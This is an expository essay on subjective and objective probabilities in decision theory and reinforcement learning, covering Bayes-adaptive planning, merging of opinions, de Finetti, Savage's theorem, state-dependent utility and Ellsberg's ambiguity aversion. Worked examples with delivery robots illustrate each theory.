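P(s′ | s, b, a) = ∫ b(θ) T(s′ | s, a; θ) dθ.

Once s′ is visible, Bayes' rule fixes the new belief b′, so the value of acting well satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′)],

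with the sum over next states s′. The future value depends on b′, so the agent takes into account what an action might teach it.

Suppose that each robot has two deliveries to make. A climb earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, a detour by the lift earns 0.6 for certain, and there is no discounting. Two detours earn 1.2. If robot A tries the ramp first, it expects 0.5 from the first delivery. Half the time it succeeds, and a second climb is then worth 0.82. Otherwise its prediction drops to 0.18 and it takes the lift for 0.6. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.21, so robot A should climb, although the first climb on its own is worth less than the detour. For robot B the same plan is worth about 0.87, and it should take the lift twice. (Over a long enough series of deliveries robot B should try the ramp too, since it would gain 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per delivery on average from knowing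 the grip.)

Robot A's best plan depends on its past. It stands at the foot of the ramp before both deliveries, but on the second it should climb if the first climb succeeded and take the lift if it failed. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) makes the general point that the optimal policy is not Markov in the visible state, but becomes Markov when the state also includes the agent's belief.

Pitis's construction for preferences that depend on history does not cover this case. Its new states keep the original transition probabilities, so the chance of success at the foot of the ramp would be the same whatever had happened there before. But robot A's chance is 0.5 at first and 0.82 after a success.

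*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) defines the enlarged state as the visible state plus the history of states and actions. The agent sees all of this and can compute every transition probability of the enlarged process from its prior, so it meets both conditions in the top left cell of the table. But two robots with different priors and the same history of one success still have different transition probabilities for the next climb, 0.82 and 0.65. An agent's probabilities can therefore depend on its prior even when it sees its full state and knows all its transition probabilities. The paper describes the resulting actions as best for a Bayesian agent "with respect to its prior belief".

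The inference is valid if the grip counts as part of the state, since a robot that sees the full state then also sees whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.1. But it is valid only because "full observability" now includes knowledge of the probabilities, which hardly any robot that has to learn about its environment would have.

The enlarged problem is also much harder to solve. A common method keeps a count for each transition, starting from imaginary counts that express the prior, and adds one whenever the transition occurs. The counts can grow forever, so there are infinitely many states, although an exact solution is possible over a finite horizon. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the equation for V computationally intractable in general. With the camera covered, the agent doesn't know which state it has reached, so it needs a belief about the counts as well. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise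 Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a model for this bottom right cell, in which the agent also has to learn how reliable its signals are.

### Chances and the Principal Principle

The most direct defence of objective probabilities is that the ramp has a real chance of success, a physical fact like its slope. David Lewis argued in 1980 that such chances constrain what it is rational to believe. His Principal Principle can be written as

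C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

where C is a reasonable initial degree of belief and E is any evidence that bears on A only by way of its chance. A film of the outcome would not count as E. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, takes from Lewis the point that the constraint runs one way. An agent that has established or assumed that the objective probability of something is zero must also give it a subjective probability of zero, but a belief of zero does not make the objective probability zero.

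Robots A and B both obey the principle, since each would predict 0.9 if it learned that the chance was 0.9, and 0.1 if it learned that the chance was 0.1. Their predictions of 0.5 and 0.26 are weighted averages of these two chances, and the principle doesn't determine the weights. The robots could learn the chance from a data sheet for the tyres, but not from seeing the robot's position. A transition that happens only once, such as the first landing of a new spacecraft, may well have a chance that everyone's predictions should match, but nobody knows what that chance is.

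Seeing more might even make the chance disappear. The grid robot's moves succeed with probability 0.8 in a model whose states are squares. A fuller description would include the wear on each wheel and the dust under it. If the wheels follow deterministic laws, an agent that saw all of this and knew the laws could predict every move with certainty, and the 0.8 would summarize details that the model leaves out.

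Some philosophers think that the dynamics of a system can make such a summary objective. Take a spinning wheel with many narrow red and black sectors of equal width. A slight change in the push changes the colour it stops on, so almost any smooth distribution over pushes gives red a probability close to one half. The general theorem is known as the method of arbitrary functions. De Canson, in the thesis paper *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, considers three ways in which dynamics might make probabilities objective. They might make them features of the world, open to objective evaluation, or robust at a high level of description. De Canson argues that the method establishes none of the three. One possible reason to doubt that the wheel's probabilities are objective is that the argument starts from a distribution over pushes, which somebody has to supply.

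### Agreement through repetition

Without a data sheet, the robots can keep trying the ramp. If they watch the same climbs and the first three succeed, A's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.82, then 0.89, then about 0.899. B's rises from 0.26 to 0.65, then 0.86, then about 0.896. The gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to less than half a point.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962, now called the merging of opinions. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states a version for agents who are uncertain about a parameter. If their priors give probability zero to the same events, their probabilities for all future events eventually become close. With a coin, this applies both to the next flip and to statements such as "more than half of the remaining flips will land heads". Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*,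 traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and says it became popular in Bayesian statistics because it gives subjective probabilities "an element of objectivity".

This is the best argument for a link between full observability and agreement on probabilities, because the robots can count successes only if they see where each climb ends. But the theorem also requires conditions that full observability does not guarantee.

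One is the condition on zeros, which mathematicians call absolute continuity. If robot C gives the value 0.9 a prior probability of zero, it predicts 0.1 before the first climb and still predicts 0.1 after a hundred successes in a row. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary, as well as sufficient, for opinions to merge. If one observer's probability for some events shrinks towards zero while the other's stays above a fixed level, their opinions can't merge.

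The observers also need the same data. Robot B has two deliveries to make and takes the lift both times. It sees its full state throughout, but its opinion of the ramp doesn't change because it never uses the ramp. An agent's policy determines which transitions it observes, so an agent that expects little from an action may never collect the evidence that would correct that expectation.

Rare transitions are a more serious problem. Two engineers might disagree about the chance that a robot falls down a stairwell on any one trip. The first starts at one in 1,000 and the second at one in 100,000, and each gives the starting figure the same weight as having seen one fall in that many trips. They then watch 1,000 real trips without a fall. Their estimates become one in 2,000 and one in 101,000, still about fifty times apart. For the next 10,000 trips, the first engineer puts the chance of at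 least one fall at 83 per cent and the second at 9 per cent. No employer would run a million trips and accept a hundred falls to bring their estimates within about a tenth of each other.

The theorem promises agreement in the limit and sets no deadline. If a transition happens only once, the decision comes before the evidence.

### De Finetti's alternative

De Finetti held that there are no objective chances for opinions to converge on. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) notes that he and Frank Ramsey interpreted probabilities as fair betting odds. Under this interpretation, when robot A predicts 0.5, its fair price is 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next climb succeeds.

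De Finetti then had to explain what people mean when they speak of an unknown chance, since robot A seems to have beliefs about one. His answer uses exchangeability. An agent's beliefs about a series of trials are exchangeable if the probability of any run of results depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order. For two climbs, robot A gives a probability of 0.41 to two successes, 0.41 to two failures, 0.09 to a success followed by a failure, and 0.09 to a failure followed by a success. We can calculate the probability it gives to a second success after a first, 0.41/(0.41 + 0.09) = 0.82, from these four numbers without mentioning a chance.

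De Finetti's representation theorem generalises this. If an agent's beliefs about an endless series of successes and failures are exchangeable, then there is a distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular run of n trials with k successes has probability

∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The agent's beliefs have the same form as those of someone who thinks there is a fixed chance θ but is unsure of its value. De Finetti concluded that θ is a convenient way to summarise beliefs about climbs, and that nothing in the ramp has to correspond to it. On his view, the robots come to agree because both treat the order of results as irrelevant and neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible.

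Whether the climbs are exchangeable is a judgement, and two agents who see the same climbs may disagree. An engineer who knows that tyres wear down will give more weight to the last ten climbs than to the first ten. When a transition has never occurred before, someone has to decide which earlier events count as trials of the same kind, such as climbs on other ramps or by other robots, and seeing the present state doesn't settle this.

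One can accept all of this and still use the reward theorems with shared probabilities. The word "objective" then describes an agreement between people.

### When a machine can learn a true probability

Kim starts from the opposite assumption, that true probabilities exist, and asks whether a machine with unlimited time and storage could learn them. Under Kim's definitions, a machine learns a probability only if it computes the true value on all but finitely many of an endless series of occasions and has assurance of this. A machine directly observes a probability if the whole population of relevant events is available to it in principle and it computes the true probability as a frequency in that population. In an endless series, this is the limiting relative frequency. Kim's main theorem is that a machine learns a true probability if and only if it directly observes that probability.

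The proof treats forecasting as a game between the machine and a player called Nature, who sets the true probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which it forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kim proves that a machine that learns the true probabilities is sure to be well calibrated, and then looks at how calibration can fail. In one example, which Oakes published in 1985, the true probability depends on the forecast x. It is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x otherwise. No forecast can match the true probability under this rule. If the machine forecasts 0.3, the true probability is 0.8, and if it forecasts 0.7, the true probability is 0.3.

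According to Kim, a machine can't learn if there is a real possibility that Nature will keep departing from its forecasts in this way forever. It can learn only if the departures stop and it has assurance that they have stopped. The data need not be independent, but the true probability has to stay the same along the series, and the relevant circumstances have to recur forever, so the theorem doesn't cover one-off transitions.

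Kim uses "observe" in a special sense, in which a machine observes a probability, whereas full observability means observing the state. A grid robot that sees its square on each of a thousand moves has observed a thousand results, which is fewer than the complete population Kim requires. The theorem also depends heavily on its definitions, because a machine that has computed the true value from the complete population has little left to learn. The negative half is more informative because it shows that no learning method meets the standard without direct observation, however powerful the machine.

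Engineers usually don't need to know the true probability. If 800 of the robot's thousand moves succeed, and the moves are independent with a constant chance of success, the usual 95 per cent interval for that chance runs from about 0.775 to 0.825. If sideways slips are equally likely in either direction, the direct plan on the grid reaches the good exit with a probability of about 0.86 at the bottom of this range and 0.90 at the top. Both figures are well above the 0.7 that the designer requires, so the designer can choose the direct plan.

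### Probabilities by stipulation

The simplest defence is that the modeller chose the numbers. In a simulator this is more than a convention. If the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves the robot as intended whenever the number is below 0.8, then the success probability is 0.8, to the extent that the random number generator is sound. Anyone can check this by reading the program. Reading the program also works for a transition with a probability of one in a billion, which is too rare to estimate by counting.

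Observability adds nothing to this defence, since the program still contains the 0.8 when the simulated camera is off. The defence also does not extend to a real ramp, where stipulating a probability settles only what the model contains. Suppose an engineer writes 0.9 into the robot's program as a fixed value, but the true chance is 0.1. The reward theorems still apply to the model, and the robot prefers the ramp to the lift at 0.6, although each climb really earns 0.1 on average. The robot observes every failure but still predicts 0.9 after ten of them, because fixing the value amounts to giving every other value a prior of zero. Robot A, with its even odds, would have switched to the lift after the first failure.

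## What changes if the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs?

If nobody has measured the delivery robot's chance of success on the ramp and no program contains it, the robot has only its own prediction to go on. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that decision theory can start without given probabilities and derive both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. A reward theorem can use these probabilities and keep its recursion, but we can then no longer tell from the agent's choices how much of a preference is belief and how much is value.

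### Savage's theorem

Savage separates states, consequences and acts. A state settles everything the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, such as how well the tyres grip. A consequence is what the agent ends up with, such as a prompt or late delivery. An act assigns a consequence to every state, so using the ramp might bring a prompt delivery if the tyres grip and a late one if they slip. The agent ranks the acts without being given any probabilities.

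His central axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that consequence is. Suppose the robot can leave the depot by either of two doors, but on an icy day the parcel stays in the depot whichever door the robot tries. The robot's choice of door should then not depend on whether a parcel left in the depot would be safe or stolen. The principle has the same role for acts as Independence has for lotteries, and people who choose as in Allais's example violate both.

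Savage infers an agent's beliefs from its preferences between bets. If an agent would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on a successful climb, it considers heads more likely. Two more axioms support this inference. The agent must rank any two consequences the same way whatever event it supposes has happened (leaving aside events it considers impossible), and which of two events it prefers to bet on must not depend on the prize.

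To turn these comparisons into numbers, Savage needs states that can be divided into many small events. Suppose the states include ten tosses of a coin, and the agent doesn't care which of the 1,024 possible sequences wins it the prize. If the agent would rather bet on the climb than on any 266 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 267 of them than on the climb, its probability of success is about 0.26, which is robot B's prediction. This method requires the agent to treat the sequences alike, but it doesn't require the coin to have an objective probability.

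Every act is now a lottery with the agent's own odds, and utilities follow much as they did from the designer's interview. For finitely many states, the conclusion is that the agent finds act f at least as good as act g exactly when

Σ π(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ π(s) u(g(s)),

where π(s) is its probability for state s. (Savage's own version has infinitely many states and an integral instead of the sum.) The axioms assign a single probability to every event, which Daniel Ellsberg disputed in 1961. They allow only one π, provided that the utility of a consequence doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. A prompt delivery must be worth the same whether the tyres grip or slip.

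### Roulette tickets on a horse race

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a shorter derivation in 1963. They keep lotteries with objective odds, such as spins of a roulette wheel, alongside uncertain states, such as the result of a horse race. An act gives the agent a roulette ticket, and the winning horse determines which one.

Applied to acts of this kind, the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms yield a separate utility function for each state:

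U(f) = Σ over s Σ over x of f(x | s) u(x, s),

where f(x | s) is the stated chance of outcome x on the ticket that the agent gets in state s. The formula contains no probability for s itself. Anscombe and Aumann then add an axiom of state independence: if one ticket is better than another in one state, it is better in every state that the agent considers possible. The utility functions for the different states therefore rank all tickets in the same order. As in Pitis's proof, such functions can differ only in their zero and their unit, so u(x, s) = b(s)u(x) + a(s). The agent's probability for s is b(s) divided by the sum of all the b's.

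Suppose the climb replaces the race. Changing the parcel's outcome from lost to delivered adds 0.26 to an act's value if the change applies only when the climb succeeds, and 0.74 if it applies only when the climb fails. The derivation then gives success a probability of 0.26. But the two figures measure how much is at stake in each state, so an agent would produce the same figures if it considered success and failure equally likely and cared nearly three times as much about the parcel after a failed climb.

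### The recursion with the agent's own predictions

To use beliefs in a reward theorem, we replace T(s, a) with the agent's prediction and count its belief b as part of the state, as a Bayes-adaptive process does. Pitis's proof uses the transition probabilities only to average over next states, and it doesn't matter to the proof where they came from. Applied to the enlarged state, the proof gives

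U(s, b, aΠ) = R(s, b, a) + Γ(s, b, a) E[U(s′, b′, Π)],

where the average uses the agent's own prediction and b′ is its belief after it has seen s′.

The reward now depends on b. Some of this dependence is harmless, since robot A's expected reward for a climb should rise with its predicted chance of success. But the axioms would also allow a reward that makes a robot better off merely for being confident. A designer who wants to rule that out must add another assumption.

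The proof also requires dynamic consistency, which restricts how the agent may revise its beliefs. Before its first climb, robot A gives two successes in a row a probability of 0.41. If the lift is worth 0.6, planning to climb again after a success adds 0.41 to the robot's expected reward, while planning to take the lift after a success adds only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so it plans to climb. Suppose the first climb succeeds, but the robot raises its prediction for the next climb only to 0.55. It now prefers the lift and abandons its plan, even though the plan already accounted for the success. For any prediction other than the 0.82 that Bayes' rule gives, there is some value of the lift that would make the robot reverse its preference.

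Karni (2008) proves in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that, under his axioms, an agent carries out its plan after every observation if and only if its later choices maximise expected utility with probabilities updated by Bayes' rule. So the recursion holds for an agent that updates this way, if its beliefs count as part of its state.

### The same choices from different beliefs

An observer may want to infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. After an action, the agent expects next state s′ with probability p(s′), and running program Π from there has utility u(s′, Π). The agent ranks programs by the sum of p(s′)u(s′, Π) over next states. If we replace p with any other positive probabilities q(s′) that add up to one, and multiply the utilities in each next state by p(s′)/q(s′), each term of the sum stays the same. Every program keeps its value, so the observer cannot tell from the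 choices whether the agent has p with the original utilities or q with the rescaled ones.

In the example of the lift and its two programs, the robot has to load a program before it rides. An analyst who thinks the robot considers the two floors equally likely can use the same utilities as before. An analyst who thinks the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the first floor and 0.2 to the second can multiply all first-floor utilities by 0.625 and all second-floor utilities by 2.5.

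| | Π on first floor | Π on second floor | Value of Π | Ω on first floor | Ω on second floor | Value of Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs 0.5 and 0.5, scales 1 and 1** | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| **Beliefs 0.8 and 0.2, scales 0.625 and 2.5** | 6.25 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 50 | 12 |

The analysts also agree about combined programs. For example, both assign a value of 15 to running Π on the first floor and Ω on the second. Choices among contingent plans therefore determine only the product of each next state's probability and its utility scale, which is 0.5 for each floor. They don't determine the zero of each scale. Adding 100 to every second-floor utility raises the value of all programs equally, so we can't tell from the robot's choice of program which floor it would rather be on.

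Both analysts described the robot's past choices perfectly, but the ambiguity matters when someone learns more about the lift. Suppose the building's maintenance log shows that the lift stops at the first floor 85 per cent of the time, and both analysts replace the robot's beliefs with this figure. The first now values Π at 8.5 and Ω at 6.4, and recommends Π, while the second values Π at 5.3 and Ω at 9.6, and recommends Ω.

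Stated odds remove the ambiguity if they apply to the states themselves. In Anscombe and Aumann's theory, each ticket pays out within a state, and nobody asks the agent to suppose that the states have particular odds. In Pitis's lotteries over prospects, the agent does have to suppose this. Suppose the robot is indifferent between starting on the first floor with Π for certain and starting on the second floor with an even chance of Π or Ω. With the first analyst's utilities, both options are worth 10. With the second analyst's, they are worth 6.25 and 25, so the robot's indifference rules out the second analyst's scales. An agent with purely subjective transition probabilities can therefore still have determinate utilities, as long as it also ranks lotteries with stated odds over starting points.

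Savage has no such lotteries and removes the ambiguity by assumption. His assumption is awkward to state for the lift if we treat the floors as states and what the robot does next as the consequence. The same consequence would have to be possible in both states, but a robot can't make a first-floor delivery after the lift has taken it to the second. It makes more sense to treat the unknown feature of the environment as the state and the whole trajectory as the consequence. A parcel that arrives after one successful climb is plausibly worth the same to its owner whether the tyres gave the robot a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of making the climb. Someone who values a success less when it was lucky would reject the assumption even in this form.

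### Karni's criticism

Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, and their correspondence was published in 1987. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from it. A woman believes that her paralysed husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. She will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, because she values money 81 times as much if he recovers and they can spend it together. An observer who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her in both cases would wrongly infer from her choice that she considers his recovery 90 per cent likely.

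Savage's axioms don't exclude such a person. She prefers more money to less in both states, and the event she prefers to bet on doesn't change with the prize. As Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, both descriptions of her represent the same preferences, so any axiom about preferences that holds under one holds under the other. The axioms exclude a person who prefers wine to beer in the sun and beer to wine in the rain, but not one for whom everything matters more in the sun.

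Baccelli takes another example from Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a euro is worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it doesn't, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. An observer who counts the winnings in dollars infers that the event has probability 1/2. An observer who counts them in euros sees the agent treat one euro if the event happens as equivalent to half a euro if it doesn't, and infers 1/3. If the observers know the exchange rates, they can correct for them. Karni (1992), in *Subjective Probabilities and Utility with Event-Dependent Preferences*, generalises Savage's theory along these lines, using maps that convert consequences in one event into consequences in another. In the example of the sick husband, however, observers can't look up the conversion rate.

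Karni (2008) objected that Savage's unique probability rests on a convention, which assumes that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state. No pattern of choice could refute this assumption. Even if an agent satisfies every axiom and has beliefs that take the form of probabilities, we cannot test whether Savage's π represents those beliefs.

According to Tsakas, an early view among theorists was that this doesn't matter, because all the rival descriptions predict the same choices among acts. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict which policies the woman will buy. But suppose her husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 per cent, and relies on her opinion. If the employer inferred 90 per cent from her insurance decision, he would extend the contract, although she believes the chance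 is 10 per cent. Planning repairs from a robot's revealed beliefs, or combining those beliefs with another robot's, would carry the same risk. Savage conceded in the correspondence that the problem was serious, and added: "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Remedies

Karni's remedy is to observe more kinds of choice. His agent chooses a bet and an action that may alter the odds, and may receive information first. In one of his examples, a person gets the result of a cholesterol test and then chooses a diet and an insurance policy. Suppose some policy pays exactly enough to make illness and health equally good. A person who holds it has no reason to care how a diet affects the chance of illness, so only the inconvenience of the diet matters, and a bad test result doesn't change how strongly they prefer one diet to another. Karni uses this pattern to identify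 what he calls constant utility bets. An observer can then use the agent's choices to check whether these are the same as the bets that pay the same amount in every case, as Savage's convention implies.

The lift example shows why actions that alter the odds are informative. Suppose the robot gives a second lift a 0.7 chance of stopping at the first floor, compared with 0.5 for the first lift. An analyst who keeps the scales 0.625 and 2.5 now gets 0.7/0.625 = 1.12 and 0.3/2.5 = 0.12, which add up to 1.24 rather than 1. Dividing both by 1.24 turns them into probabilities but also lowers the value of the second lift relative to the first, so the analyst may wrongly predict which lift the robot will take. Karni proves that his probabilities are unique exactly when every such rescaling gives different totals for some pair of actions.

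Karni notes that the constant utility bets this remedy needs may not exist. If no sum of money would make the woman as well off with her husband paralysed as with him healthy, there is no such bet. His formula also limits an action's effect on utility to adding or subtracting a fixed amount, like the inconvenience of a diet. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that utility that depends on the act undermines the measurement of belief, just as state-dependent utility does.

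Pitis's recursion has a dependence of this sort, because Γ may vary with the action. The analyst can multiply Γ for the second lift by 1.24 and recover every choice that the robot makes between the lifts. The same kind of adjustment works throughout a decision process. We can multiply all utilities in each state s by any positive number k(s), divide the probability of each next state s′ by k(s′), rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and adjust R and Γ to compensate, without changing the agent's choices in any state. So without the lotteries over starting points, even a complete record of an agent's choices among actions and programs would not determine its beliefs, unless we also assumed something about the discount, such as that it is the same for both lifts.

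Other remedies use preferences that ordinary choices don't reveal. In two papers titled *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980, 2016) have the agent rank both acts and lotteries over state-prize pairs. If both rankings satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and agree within each state, they yield a subjective probability and a utility that may depend on the state. Pitis's lotteries over prospects serve the same purpose, with starting states in place of states of nature and policies in place of prizes. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use the preferences the agent would have if the states had some hypothetical distribution. In each case, stipulating objective odds for the states makes it possible to identify the agent's own odds.

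Tsakas keeps to ordinary bets but adds a second uncertainty. Suppose the husband is in a trial that gives him either a drug or a placebo, each with a known chance of one half, and his wife thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10 to 30 per cent. She is offered two bets that he got the placebo, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he doesn't. Given whether he recovers, money is worth the same to her whichever treatment he got, so these bets reveal her beliefs. She gives the placebo a probability of 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to the known 0.5, so her overall probability of recovery is 0.2. Her probability of recovery with the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.1, which could not be inferred from the insurance decision. The method relies on the announced chance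 of one half, so it too uses an objective probability to measure a subjective one.

Theorists disagree about whether choices could ever be enough to reveal an agent's beliefs. Jacques Drèze, who in 1961 began the line of work that Karni continues, held that one can define a subjective probability precisely only if the agent can influence the event. Robert Nau concluded that true probabilities make sense only as a starting point, revealed by what people say. Baccelli argued in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) that a full solution requires preferences that go beyond choices. In 2019 he argued that, under certain assumptions, choices can identify beliefs even if the agent has no influence over events, and that expected utility is more exposed to the problem than its rivals. He warned that this makes the problem more complex but no less embarrassing. The dispute is less pressing for the designer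 of a machine than for an economist, because the designer may be able to read the machine's predictions from its program.

### Beliefs derived from given rewards

Reinforcement learning often starts with a reward that the designer has already chosen. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter therefore reverse the usual direction and derive probabilities from rewards and preferences. Their basic object is a contract, which lists the reward, positive or negative, that the agent gets for each possible event. They call an agent rational if it meets four conditions:

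- It regards every contract as acceptable, rejectable or both.
- A contract is acceptable exactly when the contract with all signs reversed is rejectable.
- Sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts are acceptable.
- A contract that can't lose is acceptable, and one that is certain to lose isn't.

It follows that there is exactly one set of probabilities for which the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. The proof uses geometry. The conditions force the acceptable contracts to fill one half of the space of all contracts, with a flat boundary through zero. The direction at right angles to this boundary gives the probabilities. For robot B and the ramp, the boundary passes through the contract with a reward of 74 for a success and −26 for a failure, since 0.26 × 74 = 0.74 × 26.

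Sunehag and Hutter extend this to actions that affect what happens, which gives the agent a separate set of probabilities for each action. For a finite series of decisions, they treat the agent as choosing a complete plan at the start. Its later beliefs follow from contracts that pay only if the history so far has occurred, and these beliefs agree with Bayes' rule.

The derivation relies on the agent having an opinion about every contract. An agent with a single task may not need probabilities. For its last delivery, Robot B can choose correctly between the ramp and a lift worth 0.6 if it knows only that the ramp's chance of success is below 0.6. Sunehag and Hutter make the same point with two pizza companies whose pizzas are equally good and cost the same. A customer only needs to know which company is more likely to deliver on time.

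The theory avoids the problem of scale by assuming that a reward of 1 means the same whatever happens. Without this assumption, the problem returns. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two buildings it is in, and the most it could earn is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. One agent gives the buildings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and maximises its expected reward. Another gives them 0.5 each and maximises its expected share of the most it could earn. A policy that earns x in the first building and y in the second is worth 0.8x + 0.2y to the first agent and 0.5x + 0.125y to the second. The second value is always 0.625 times the first, so both agents choose the same policy. Sunehag and Hutter prove this equivalence in general and note that the two criteria diverge once the agents update their beliefs. They diverge because the second agent recalculates its shares using the most it could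 still earn. If the scales stayed fixed at 1 and 4, Bayes' rule would change both agents' weights in the same proportions, and they would keep choosing the same policy however much they learned.

When there are infinitely many possible events, the axioms also allow an agent to give every single event probability zero. For example, an agent might judge a contract by its average reward over an endless list of events, so that no single event makes any difference to it. To exclude such agents, Sunehag and Hutter add the condition that the decision about a contract must match the decision about the same contract cut off after sufficiently many events.

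### Propositions instead of acts

Savage's agent must rank every function from states to consequences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that this includes absurd acts, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Savage's agent also has no probabilities for its own acts. In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in which the agent ranks propositions. "The tyres grip", "the robot takes the ramp" and "the parcel arrives late" are all in the same ranking, and each has a probability P and a desirability U. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses this framework to model agents that refine their own values, and treats the available acts as one way of dividing up the possibilities.

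If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

We can use these averages to infer an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Suppose X and Y are equally desirable, and a third proposition Z, which excludes both, is worse. If the agent prefers "X or Z" to "Y or Z", it must consider X more probable than Y, because X raises the average more. Bolker's axioms require such comparisons to be consistent. They also assume that one can divide any proposition into more specific ones without end.

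This approach avoids imaginary gambles, but as the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes, it doesn't determine a unique probability. Suppose a successful climb and a failed one each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. We can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + cU, where U is its desirability and c is a constant, and divide its desirability by the same amount. With c = 0.6, success and failure get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and desirabilities of 0.625 and −2.5. The averaging formula still holds, and the ranking of propositions stays the same as long as 1 + cU is positive for every proposition. This leaves less freedom than Savage's framework without its assumption, where each state could have its own scale, because here the single number c controls the change everywhere.

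Either of two additions restores uniqueness. The first is to let the agent state directly which of two propositions it considers more probable, which would distinguish 0.5 from 0.8. The second is to require that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, so that any c other than zero makes 1 + cU negative for some proposition. The second addition isn't available in ordinary reinforcement learning, where bounded rewards and a fixed discount factor below 1 keep every utility within limits.

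## What if no single set of probabilities is justified?

The theories of belief in the previous section give the agent exactly one probability for each event, even if nobody else can find out what it is. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices that many reasonable people make and that no such probabilities can explain. He considered this behaviour "deliberate and orderly".

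Ellsberg's best-known example uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The agent first chooses between winning a prize if the ball is red and winning the same prize if it is black. It then chooses between winning the prize if the ball is black or yellow and winning it if the ball is red or yellow.

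Many people bet on red in the first case and on black or yellow in the second. These bets have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3, whereas the chances for the rejected bets are unknown. If someone who chooses this way has a single probability for each colour, the first choice requires P(red) > P(black), but the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). No utility function removes the contradiction, because the prize is always the same. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since a yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair.

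Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, cites surveys that found such behaviour in many settings. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, looked for the point at which people become indifferent between bets with known and unknown odds, and found that aversion to unknown odds was only a secondary phenomenon.

### Judging each act by its worst case

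Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, proposed in 1989 that the agent has a set C of probability distributions and values an act f by its worst expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s)).

For the urn, C can contain every possible mixture, from no black balls to sixty. If the prize has utility 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. A bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, and a bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls. This agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices, preferring red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow.

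The theory replaces Independence with weaker axioms. An agent's preference between two acts must stay the same when it mixes both with the same lottery, provided the lottery has stated odds. And if the agent is indifferent between two acts, a coin toss between them must be at least as good as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails wins with probability 1/3, whatever the mixture in the urn, so the coin toss is worth more than either bet. This blocks a step in Pitis's proof that requires a coin toss between two programs to be worth the average of the two.

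### A plan that the agent abandons

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, add a stage to the example. After the draw, an assistant looks at the ball and announces whether it is yellow. Suppose the agent wins the prize if it is, and otherwise must bet on red or black. Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to a bet on black or yellow, which is worth 2/3. Planning to bet on red amounts to a bet on red or yellow, which is worth 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

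The assistant then announces that the ball is not yellow, and the agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. If b is the proportion of black balls in the urn, the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 when b = 2/3 to 1 when b = 0. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is now worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

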